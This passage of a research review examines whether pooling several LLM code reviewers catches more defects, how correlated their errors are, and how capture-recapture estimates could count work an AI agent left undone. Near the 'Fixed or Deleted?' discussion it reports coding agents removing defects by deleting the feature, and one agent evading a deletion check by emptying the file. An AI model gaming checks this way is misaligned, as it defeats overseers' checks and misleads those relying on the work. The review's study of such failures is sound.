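Short programs with hidden tests are an artificial task, but Stone (2026), in *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, analysed two months of reviews at a software team. Two to four models independently reviewed each of 18 pieces of work, mostly code, and a human decided which findings were real, confirming 154 defects. Eight model versions from five developers took part. The weakest, Gemini 3.1, found 15.4% of the confirmed defects in the work it reviewed. The other seven found between 47% and 64%, with confidence intervals too wide to rank them. Of the 154 defects, 87 (56.5%) were singletons, meaning that only one model found them.

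The list of confirmed defects came almost entirely from the models' own findings, so a defect that every model missed is not on it. Stone acknowledges that this makes every recall figure an upper bound. If the list contained only three quarters of the real defects, GPT-5.5's recall would be 45% instead of 59.5%. The team's records show that severe defects turned up after several rounds of multi-model review, so some defects certainly escaped. A Claude model that helped draft the list was also one of the reviewers.

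Stone reports that one developer's models found 33.6% of the defects on the list on average, two developers' models found 57.1%, three found 74.6%, and all five found 100%, which is true by definition. The 33.6% figure understates what one reviewer can do, because it counts defects in work that the developer's models never saw. Kimi K2.6, for instance, found 47 of the 100 confirmed defects in the work it reviewed, but the average counts this as 47 of 154. Part of the increase from one developer to two therefore comes from reviewing more of the work.

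Of the 76 defects that GPT-5.5 and Kimi found in the work they both reviewed, both models found 27, or 36%. Stone takes low overlap as a sign that the models have different blind spots, but chance alone could produce it. Two independent reviewers with recall of 59.5% and 47% would both find 28% of all defects and together find 79%, an overlap of about 36%. If the list of known defects is missing a quarter of all defects, chance would produce an overlap of only about 25%, and the two models would be finding the same defects more often than independent reviewers do. The study's data are not enough to determine which is true, because that depends on the defects nobody found.

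Benchmarks that take their defects from another source give lower figures. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced 174 reported bugs in open-source Python projects to the changes that introduced them, then gave those changes to nine review systems. The best two detected about a third of the bugs. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, detected 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful in some way. Newer models have since overtaken the ones these systems used, so the best detection rate is probably now higher than a third. The comparison still suggests that a list built from reviewers' own findings overstates the share of defects they detect.

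Pereira and colleagues also had models criticise and revise their own reviews, which raised detection by 3 to 13 percentage points. Self-revision is easier to organise than a panel, but the second pass builds on the first, so the two passes do not count as independent reviewers for a capture-recapture estimate.

### Repeating one model or adding another

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews by the same model with pairs by different models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. Two fresh Claude reviews together found 64 of the 150 errors, or 42.7%. One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85, or 56.7%.

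GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer in this comparison, so much of the mixed pair's improvement may come from using a stronger model rather than a different one. On the 29 pieces where Song could compare them, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, a difference small enough to be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, did no better alone than a fresh Claude review.

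The mixed pair also did worse than two independent reviewers would have. Its reviews found 37% and 43% of the errors separately, so two independent reviews would have found 64% between them. In Song's repeated runs, two reviews by the same model shared 52% to 62% of their combined findings, and Claude's reviews shared 37% to 46% with those by other developers' models.

All the models were poor at finding omissions. Four of the set-ups that Song compared found 35% to 58% of the factual errors but only 14% to 21% of the missing functions. Adding a second model of this kind does little to catch more omissions, because both models are poor at finding them.

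Mahmud's hardware test shows how little repeating a review with the same model can help. It contains 114 pairs of modules, one correct and one defective, and the reviewer sees one module at a time. Mahmud ran three models five times on each module and took a majority vote of each model's answers. A model's five answers were identical for 93% to 94% of the modules, and voting never improved accuracy. A vote among three models from different developers was more accurate, scoring 97.4% when Mahmud chose the models on one part of the data and tested them on another. But one of the twelve models, Claude Haiku 5.5, also scored 97.4% on its own.

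Other studies found equally little benefit. In *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), the combination of code reviewers that did best on one dataset only tied the strongest single reviewer on another, at 73.5%. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) pooled the findings of Claude Haiku 4.5 and one other model at a time. The second model mostly found the same bugs and added its own false alarms, so the overall score fell. For 19 of the 150 samples, none of the five models tested found anything.

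There is less direct evidence on several models from one developer. Stone's team always used the latest Claude model, so successive versions almost never reviewed the same work. The best available evidence comes from studies of errors on questions with known answers.

### How strongly the models' errors are related

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models often gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, and related models did so most often. Two Llama 3 models from Meta, one of which builds on the other, agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Choosing models from different developers does not guarantee different errors. A Google model and a model from the company Writer have no publicly known connection, but they agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also agreed more often when wrong, so models may not become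 more independent as they improve.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how much it helps to pair models from different developers. They had 15 models judge whether claims were true, and looked for false claims that both members of a pair accepted. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different model families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. These figures come from a method that infers a model's judgement from its internal activity. With a second method of this kind, the mixed pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs.

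The reason is arithmetical. If two reviewers have error rates p and q, and their errors have correlation r, then

both wrong = p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

If two reviewers each miss half of the defects and their misses are independent, both will miss the same 25%. That overlap rises to 34% if their misses have a correlation of 0.36, and to 31.5% if the correlation is 0.26. For two reviewers who each miss 40%, the overlap is about 25% even at the higher correlation. Accuracy therefore matters more than diversity at these levels, which fits Song's result with the stronger model. The correlations come from true-or-false questions, so the exact numbers may not apply to defects.

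Small correlations between pairs of models also limit how much information a large panel can provide. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading models that judged other models' work together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

### What the extra false alarms cost

Dong's sample makes false alarms look rarer than they would be in use, because it has nearly as many defective programs as correct ones, while the two rounds of programming produced 910 correct programs and 110 defective ones. If the sample is representative, Terra's eight readings would flag 33 defective programs and about 146 correct ones. Adding Astra's and Haiku's readings would flag 20 more defective programs and about 180 more correct ones, or nine false alarms for each extra defective program. Adding the sentence to Terra's instructions would flag 34 more defective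 programs, with between five and six false alarms for each.

At ten minutes per check, using the extra models takes about 100 minutes of checking for each additional defective program found, and adding the extra sentence takes about 65. That may still be efficient compared with the nearly seven hours per additional defect in the railway study, though short Python programs are much easier to check than a requirements document. Because the models take only seconds to read, most of the work in N-fold inspection shifts from the reviewers to the person who merges and checks their lists.

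False alarms are common in other tests too. The twelve models in Mahmud's study rejected correct hardware modules 325 times and accepted defective ones 59 times. Some of the models invented requirements that were not in the specification. In Song's study, 187 of the 1,995 false alarms from models other than Claude seemed to reflect gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In most of these, the model claimed that some feature or tool did not exist. Adding a model can therefore bring new kinds of false alarm as well as new findings.

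*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) found that many apparent false alarms, in which reviewers rejected supposedly correct programs, concerned code that was defective. Among correct programs whose labels had passed an audit, six reviewers still rejected 10.6% when asked only for a verdict and 16.0% when also asked to explain it and propose a fix. Dong followed up on 20 flagged programs that had passed every hidden test, running them on inputs given in the findings. Two programs produced a different answer from the reference solution, nine produced the same answer, and for the other nine the findings included no usable input.

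A team can reduce false alarms by acting only on findings that two models share. In Mahmud's data, rejecting a hardware module only if both Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected it cut false rejections to 0.9%, but let 3.5% of the defective modules through. Rejecting a module if either Haiku or Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected it caught every defect, but also rejected 14% of the correct modules. Requiring agreement works well there because the models were already finding nearly every defect. In Stone's data, it would have discarded all 87 singletons, which were more than half of the confirmed defects.

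Checking the pooled findings before acting on them keeps more of the benefit. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SWR-Bench* on 1,000 changes to open-source projects. They had a model merge several reviews and keep only the points it considered valid, much like the moderator in an N-fold inspection. This improved the F1 score, which combines recall and precision, by up to 43.67%, but the starting point was low. The best existing tool in their main comparison found 23% of the issues, and only 17% of its findings matched a known issue. Five runs of one model agreed on just 27 issues, so merging could draw on a good deal of variation between runs.

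Mixing models is therefore easiest to justify when the second model is at least as capable as the first and someone can check its findings. Adding a weaker model, or leaving findings unchecked, may make the team worse off. Improving the instructions is worth trying first, since Dong needed less checking per defect with better instructions than with more models.

### When models agree on something false

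It seems natural to check a finding less carefully when two reviewers report it. Stone's team found that when models from different developers independently flagged the same line, the finding was usually real, though Stone gives no figures. In Mahmud's test, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict on 219 of the 228 modules, and only two of those verdicts were wrong.

Agreement is weaker evidence when the reviewers are less accurate or more alike. The majority vote of five GPT-5.4 runs was wrong on 38 of Mahmud's modules, and on 28 of those all five runs gave the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although on 98.4% of the questions at least one of the 15 was right. *When LLMs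 Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared some confident errors, but its sample was too small to establish how common these are.

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a campaign that used more than 80 agents on the same software. Ten AI reviewers unanimously confirmed a serious security flaw that did not exist, and another instance of the model refuted the finding by compiling and testing the software. Reviewers also unanimously rejected a flaw that later proved to be real. Agarwal's process discarded about 79% of some 171 candidate findings. A reviewer from a different model family rejected about five of the discarded findings, all of them false and let through by the earlier reviewers.

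Shared instructions can also produce shared false alarms. Dong had Terra review programs that each solved one step of a larger scientific problem, but the instructions opened with the whole problem. In eight readings, Terra flagged 68.7% of the correct programs, in some cases because the program did not solve the whole problem. When the instructions named the step as the task, the share flagged fell to 36.0% for correct programs and from 87.7% to 72.8% for defective ones. Other models given the original instructions might have made the same mistake.

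Gorbett and colleagues found that up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. They propose a partial check that needs no answer key, which is to ask each model about a claim and its opposite. A model that accepts both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72 must be wrong about one of them, and if two models both do so, they share an error. With this check, they could show that at least 11% of the jointly accepted claims were false. The check cannot reveal a mistake when both models accept a false claim and reject its opposite.

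Ordinary software can catch some errors that models share, because it does not judge plausibility. Dong compared Terra with fixed checks on 280 small tables of scientific data, half of which contained a planted fault. The checks found 92 of the 140 faulty tables and raised no false alarms. Terra found 65 and wrongly flagged four sound tables. Together they found 112, because Terra caught swapped columns and mixed units that the checks missed. But neither method can replace knowing the right answer. In a second test, Dong altered scientific results so that the report, the data file and the log all gave the same wrong number. The fixed checks compared those records with each other and missed all 25 cases, while Terra flagged 23, usually by working out the result from the code.

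## Estimating the work an agent left out

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by editing files and running commands. It can do part of the task badly or leave part of it undone. Once someone has decided what to count, several reviewers could list the undone work separately, and the same capture-recapture formulas could be applied to their lists.

### What counts as one missing item

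Suppose a company asks an agent to move its billing service to a new database. The agent copies the data and rewrites the queries, but leaves out two tests, a configuration file and a rollback script that would switch the service back if the move failed.

If an agent leaves out two tests, a configuration file and a rollback script, that makes four missing items, or three if both tests belong in the same file. If the configuration file should contain six settings and the rollback script should restore three tables, counting each setting and table separately gives eleven.

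A finer division also makes the reviewers look more thorough, because anyone who notices that the configuration file is missing is counted as finding all six of its settings. Suppose reviewer A notices the missing configuration file and rollback script, and reviewer B notices the missing configuration file and one of the missing tests. If the missing work is divided into four items, A and B have each found two and share one. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 2 × 2 / 1 = 4, so they seem to have found three quarters of the missing items. If the same work is divided into eleven items, A has found nine, B has found seven, and they share six. The estimate is then 9 × 7 / 6 = 10.5, so they seem to have found 95%.

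A workable definition of a missing item is a part that the task required, that the output lacks, and that someone could write and check separately. By that definition, the agent left out four items. The reviewers need the definition before they start, because people and models divide the same material differently. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had models list the facts that a doctor's note should record from each consultation. Even after the researchers kept only the core facts, the lists averaged 24.8 to 32.6 items, depending on the source of the consultations. Human authors who listed the facts for some of the consultations averaged 24.1.

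The count also depends on what the request required. Suppose someone asks an agent to move the billing service and doesn't mention a rollback script. If the company's rules require one for every database change, its absence is an omission. Otherwise, a reviewer who reports it missing may have found a real gap or raised a false alarm, and only the person who made the request can decide which. Until that person decides, the number of omissions could be either three or four.

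Such cases may be common, since most of the defective programs that Dong's reviewers never flagged seemed to have descriptions of this kind. Reviewers also often miss that a request leaves something open. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) deleted conditions from documents that described software tasks, but kept the code that met those conditions. One such condition might be a rule for scoring unanswered questions, which can reverse a ranking of AI models. They asked eight models which important behaviour the documents no longer specified. The best model scored 0.49 out of 1, or 0.56 with a tool that organised the evidence for it. A team should therefore keep a separate list of unsettled items and ask the requester about them before calculating anything.

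### Several reviewers of one output

The most direct design is modeled on an ordinary inspection. The team saves a fixed copy of the agent's output and gives it to each reviewer, along with the original request and the project's rules. Working separately, each reviewer lists the missing items. Someone then strikes out anything that is present after all or that the task did not require, matches the remaining entries across the lists, and applies a capture-recapture formula to the counts.

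Suppose two reviewers of a larger migration list 7 and 6 missing items, with 5 in common. Together they have found 8 different items, and the estimated total is 7 × 6 / 5 = 8.4, so almost nothing seems left to find.

Now suppose the agent also left out four more items that neither reviewer could infer from the request or the code. For example, the finance department runs a monthly report that reads the old database directly, and a contract obliges the company to archive the old records. The true total is now 12, but the reviewers' lists are unchanged, so the estimate stays at 8.4, as it would with forty such items. The relative error is −30%, and 4 items are undetected, compared with an estimated 0.4.

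The 95% interval of 8 to 15 happens to include 12, but it is that wide only because the lists are short. It would be the same if there were forty hidden items.

If the company counts only work that someone could have inferred from the instructions, the true total is 8 and the estimate is good. But the finance report will still fail. If the other assumptions hold, the design can therefore give a reasonable estimate of how much inferable work is missing, but it cannot show whether the service is ready to use.

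### Several agents doing the same task

In the other design, several agents do the same task separately, each with its own copy of the project. Someone divides each output into parts and matches the parts across outputs. If two of three agents wrote a rollback script, the third may have left out something necessary, and a person decides whether the task required it. This would be wastefully expensive with human programmers, but running an agent three times may cost little.

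*Harness-Bench* (2026) shows the kind of omission such a comparison could find. It gave the same tasks to 70 combinations of an AI model and a harness, the software that lets a model use files and tools. In a task that involved applying a company's policies, 64 of the 70 made the main rulings correctly, but 21 failed to cite an exception that applied to a missing receipt. If each run has a 30% chance of leaving out the exception, three independent runs will all leave it out only about 3% of the time.

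In another task, the same model worked under two harnesses and received details of two valid attachments, a revised CV and a declaration. Under one harness it kept both, but under the other it downloaded only the CV, recorded the declaration as missing and sent the applicant an unnecessary reminder. It later verified the files it had selected. This check could not reveal a file it had never downloaded, but comparing the two outputs does.

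The comparison is less useful for estimating what all the agents left out. Suppose a migration has 12 required parts. Every agent produces the eight obvious ones, and each agent has a 25% chance of producing each of the other four. On average, two agents will produce 9 parts each, share 8.25, and produce 9.75 different parts between them. The estimated total is 9 × 9 / 8.25, or about 9.8, which implies that their combined work is almost complete, but it is missing more than two parts. The estimate is too low because the obvious parts inflate the overlap, just as easy defects do.

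The parts that only one agent produced are also hard to interpret. Some are required work that the other agents forgot, some are optional extras, and some belong to a different solution. For example, an agent that keeps both databases running during the move may not need the same rollback script as one that switches over at once. If the person matching the outputs counts all these parts, the estimated total is too high and isn't an estimate of required work. If no agent knows about the finance report, adding more outputs won't reveal it.

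### How well agent output fits the assumptions

Agents often leave out only a few items per task, which is too few for these formulas. If an output lacks three items and each of two reviewers has a 60% chance of noticing each one, there is a 26% chance that no item is noticed by both. In the NASA data, Chao's estimators were still unreliable with six defects. A company could pool the findings from a hundred similar tasks to get larger counts, but this would only estimate how much agents left out across all the tasks, not show which outputs were incomplete.

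When an output has many omissions, reviewers may stop early. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.3 found 94% of planted security flaws when a C file contained one, but only 46% when it contained nine. Current models may be more persistent, but if two reviewers stop after listing the same few obvious omissions, the large overlap between their lists will make the output look nearly complete.

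An AI reviewer may also resemble the agent too closely. If the agent never thought of some necessary work, a reviewer with the same training may not think of it either. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes instructions warning an AI verifier not to repeat the agent's error. Such a warning may make the verifier more careful, but it contains no information about the archiving contract. If the agent instead planned a test and forgot to write it, a fresh session of the same model could easily notice the omission.

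The output must not change between reviews. Suppose the agent adds two of the five shared items after the first reviewer finishes. The second reviewer then lists only four items, three of them shared, and the estimate rises from 8.4 to 7 × 4 / 3 = 9.3, even though less work is missing.

Repairs can also create omissions. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), researchers asked coding agents to fix problems that a proposed code change had introduced. Some agents removed the defect by deleting the new feature that contained it. In ten cases, the agent left out a test that the project required. Adding a check for deletions led agents to keep the feature and rewrite the code, though one agent got around the check by emptying the file instead of deleting it.

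Matching two reviewers' findings is harder for missing items than for other defects, because there is no line of text for both reviewers to point to. One reviewer may write that the move cannot be undone, while the other writes that a script is missing. If nobody realises that these are the same item, the estimate rises from 8.4 to 10.5. A comment such as "needs more tests" may also refer to one missing item or several.

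### The closest trial counted missing log entries

No published trial appears to have used capture-recapture to estimate the work an agent left undone and compared the result with a known total. The closest study examined actions that an agent had taken but that were missing from its logs. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, replayed recorded agent sessions on a test system while repeatedly shutting down the components that forward the logs. Each run contained 316 to 353 actions, and on average 6.8% of them appeared in neither the logs nor the final state of the system.

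The estimate used two lists. One combined the logs kept by the sender and the receiver of each action. The other came from the final state, which shows an action's effects unless a later action has overwritten them. The 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, and the estimate was typically wrong by about four actions. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults, mostly late calls on the laptop that ran the test. If those runs count as failures, the interval's coverage falls from 97% to 90%.

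When Theodoro used only the sender's and receiver's logs, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs. Both logs lost records in the same outages, so their overlap was a poor basis for estimating what was missing from both. The final state helped because actions were missing from it for a different reason.

The estimate could also fail without warning. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that the final state could not show. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, yet it was barely wider than before. In another simulation, matching records by what each action did instead of by an exact identifier reduced the success rate for one set of tasks from 95% to 40%. Losing records in blocks of 12 reduced it to 56% for another set. A missing configuration file with six settings is a small example of such a block.

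These results are more encouraging for log entries than for omissions, because an action has an identifier and usually leaves a trace, while a script that nobody wrote has neither. An agent may also take hundreds of actions but leave out only four items. For omissions, the closest equivalent of the final state would be a trial of the finished work, such as rehearsing a rollback on a test copy of the service. This could expose omissions that reviewers with similar knowledge had all missed, but only those that affect the rehearsal.

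Theodoro cites two related attempts to apply the method to AI output. One used it to estimate how complete AI security audits were. In the other, several AI judges looked for mislabelled data, and the resulting intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a plain count.

### An empty list and a misused success rate

One paper applies these formulas to AI-generated work, but it misuses them. *Context Engineering* (Calboreanu, 2026) proposes a procedure for giving AI tools the documents they need, in which one tool produces the work and a different one audits it. Claude wrote a draft of the paper, and ChatGPT audited it and reported 12 problems, including a claim falsely attributed to the researcher Andrej Karpathy and some omissions, such as missing figures.

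Calboreanu treats Claude as the first reviewer, with no findings, and ChatGPT as the second, with 12. The Lincoln-Petersen formula can't be used because it divides by the overlap, which is zero. Chapman's formula estimates the total as (0 + 1) × (12 + 1) / (0 + 1) − 1 = 12.

This result contains no information about undetected problems. When one list is empty, Chapman's formula always returns the length of the other list, so no problems seem to remain undetected. If ChatGPT had reported 50 problems, for example, the estimate would have been 50. The paper does acknowledge that the confidence interval is extremely wide.

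Claude's empty list is not a review either, because Claude was writing the draft and could have corrected any problem it noticed. The audit could find only the problems that were left, so zero overlap does not show that ChatGPT notices things that Claude cannot. A valid comparison would have required a fresh session of Claude to review the finished draft.

The paper's summary of findings gives the same estimate of 12 but states that the first pass found only 7, and rates this as strong evidence that one audit is not enough. In the calculation, the auditor found all 12. One audit may well be insufficient, since later audits of the same paper found more problems, including overstated claims of novelty. But the author had restructured the text between audits, and the formula did not predict the additional problems.

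Elsewhere the paper calculates the share of defects two tools would detect together. The author accepted 110 of 200 pieces of work produced by AI tools, or 55%, at the first attempt. The paper treats this as each tool's chance of detecting a defect and multiplies the miss rates, which gives 1 − 0.45 × 0.45, or about 80%.

The 55% measures how often one person was satisfied with a tool's work, not the share of defects the tool would find as a reviewer. A tool that writes excellent reports could still be a poor auditor. Even if 55% were the right figure, the multiplication assumes that the tools miss defects independently. If their misses had correlations of 0.26 to 0.36, which Gorbett and colleagues found for judgements of true and false claims, two such reviewers would together find 71% to 73% of the defects.

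The error grows with the number of reviewers. Nine independent reviewers who each find 55% of the defects would together find 99.9%. But Kohli tested nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* and found them equivalent to only about two independent votes. If the same were true of reviewers looking for defects, nine of them would find about 80%.

### Deleting known parts

A team can adapt Mills's defect-planting method to omissions by deleting parts of a complete piece of work and counting how many deletions the reviewers report.

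*AbsenceBench* (2025), an early test of whether models notice omissions, showed them poems, number sequences and code changes alongside copies with parts removed. The models did poorly, although a simple program could have compared the two texts. Reviewing an agent's work is normally harder because the reviewer has no complete version to compare it with.

Fox and colleagues set a more realistic task. They added, altered or removed one fact in a clinical note, gave an AI judge the transcript of the consultation, and tested whether it scored the changed note below the original. Guessing would be right half the time. Eight versions of the judge were right 79% to 94% of the time for added or altered facts, but only 50% to 63% of the time for removed ones. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so this weakness may be specific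 to models.

Facts were hard to delete cleanly. About a third appeared in more than one place in a note. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed a check by other models. The rest failed mostly because the fact survived somewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Similarly, in software, if someone deletes a rollback script but leaves a reference to it in the instructions, the reviewer has a clue that a real omission would not provide.

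Measured recall also depends heavily on which defects researchers plant. Nam, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation*, inserted 27 defects into medical manuscripts and related files, one per copy. One model with one prompt found 11 in a single attempt. Fixed software checks found all 27 and raised no false alarms on the clean versions, but each check was designed for the kind of defect it caught.

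Only some of the 27 were omissions, such as an analysis that the manuscript promised but never reported. The model found that one. Others were in the analysis code or the reference file and mostly did not show in the text. Nine broke style conventions, such as a limit on dashes, which a general reviewer may not consider errors. The table shows how the model's recall changes when some of these are left out. The last column is for a hypothetical case in which the same model reports six real omissions in another document.

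| Planted defects counted | Found | Recall | Estimated real omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11 of 27 | 41% | 14.7 |
| Without code and reference-file defects | 10 of 20 | 50% | 12 |
| Also without style defects | 9 of 11 | 82% | 7.3 |

The estimated number of undetected omissions therefore ranges from about one to nearly nine. Nam and colleagues warn that their test does not measure how many naturally occurring errors their software checks would miss. Planting one defect per copy makes the results easy to interpret, but recall may be lower when a document has many defects, as it was for the security flaws.

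Planted omissions may also be easier to find than real ones. Testers plant omissions by deleting parts of the agent's output, so they couldn't have planted the missing finance report, which the agent never produced.

### Checking against a list drawn from the request

A team can also avoid estimation by listing everything the request requires and checking each item. In the migration, the list would include "a script that restores the old database" and "a test for failed payments". The team would then know how many items are present, such as 9 of 12, and which are missing.

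AI reviewers detect omissions considerably better when they check for specific facts than when they are asked what might be missing. None of the eight AI judges that Fox and colleagues tested with the open question flagged incomplete notes reliably more often than complete ones. Rewording the question or taking a vote did not make detection usable. When a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each in the note, it detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt with the same procedure detected 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Most incomplete notes still passed, particularly when another section repeated the missing fact.

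In software, checks can be stricter because a reviewer can run the result. The verifier in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* must test each requirement on the actual product and may mark it as met only if the test shows that it is. It should not accept a weaker sign of success, such as a program that runs without producing the required result. Existing tests may be too weak. Sun and colleagues made 500 changes that caused programs to depart from their documentation, yet the programs still passed all their existing tests.

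*DuMateBench* (2026) uses a similar list to score agents. A model drafts small checks for each task, people review them, and a task counts as complete only if every check passes. This acceptance rule is clear, but it treats an output that lacks one item the same as one that lacks ten.

When a task specifies all the material to be reviewed, the unread part can be counted directly. For example, if an agent has to review a set of files, its log shows which lines it opened, though it may open a line without examining it properly. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used such logs to measure the share of the material that agents had read, and also measured how many planted items they reported. Over 1,200 runs, agents read more of the material and reported more planted items when they had to delegate work to other agents.

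For most tasks, the list is only as complete as its source. Fox and colleagues tested models on consultations whose facts they had written down. The models recovered 646 of the 650 facts because the transcripts contained nearly all of them. A one-line request to move a database contains far less, so someone has to add the project's rules and the needs of everyone who uses the service. The company should ask the finance department what it needs before the agent starts.

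Two people could also draw up the list separately and use capture-recapture on the requirements themselves. If one lists 30 requirements, the other lists 28, and 24 are on both lists, the estimated total is 35, of which they have listed 34 between them. The larger counts make this estimate more stable than one based on a few omissions. But if neither person knows about the finance report, it will be missing from both lists and from the estimate.
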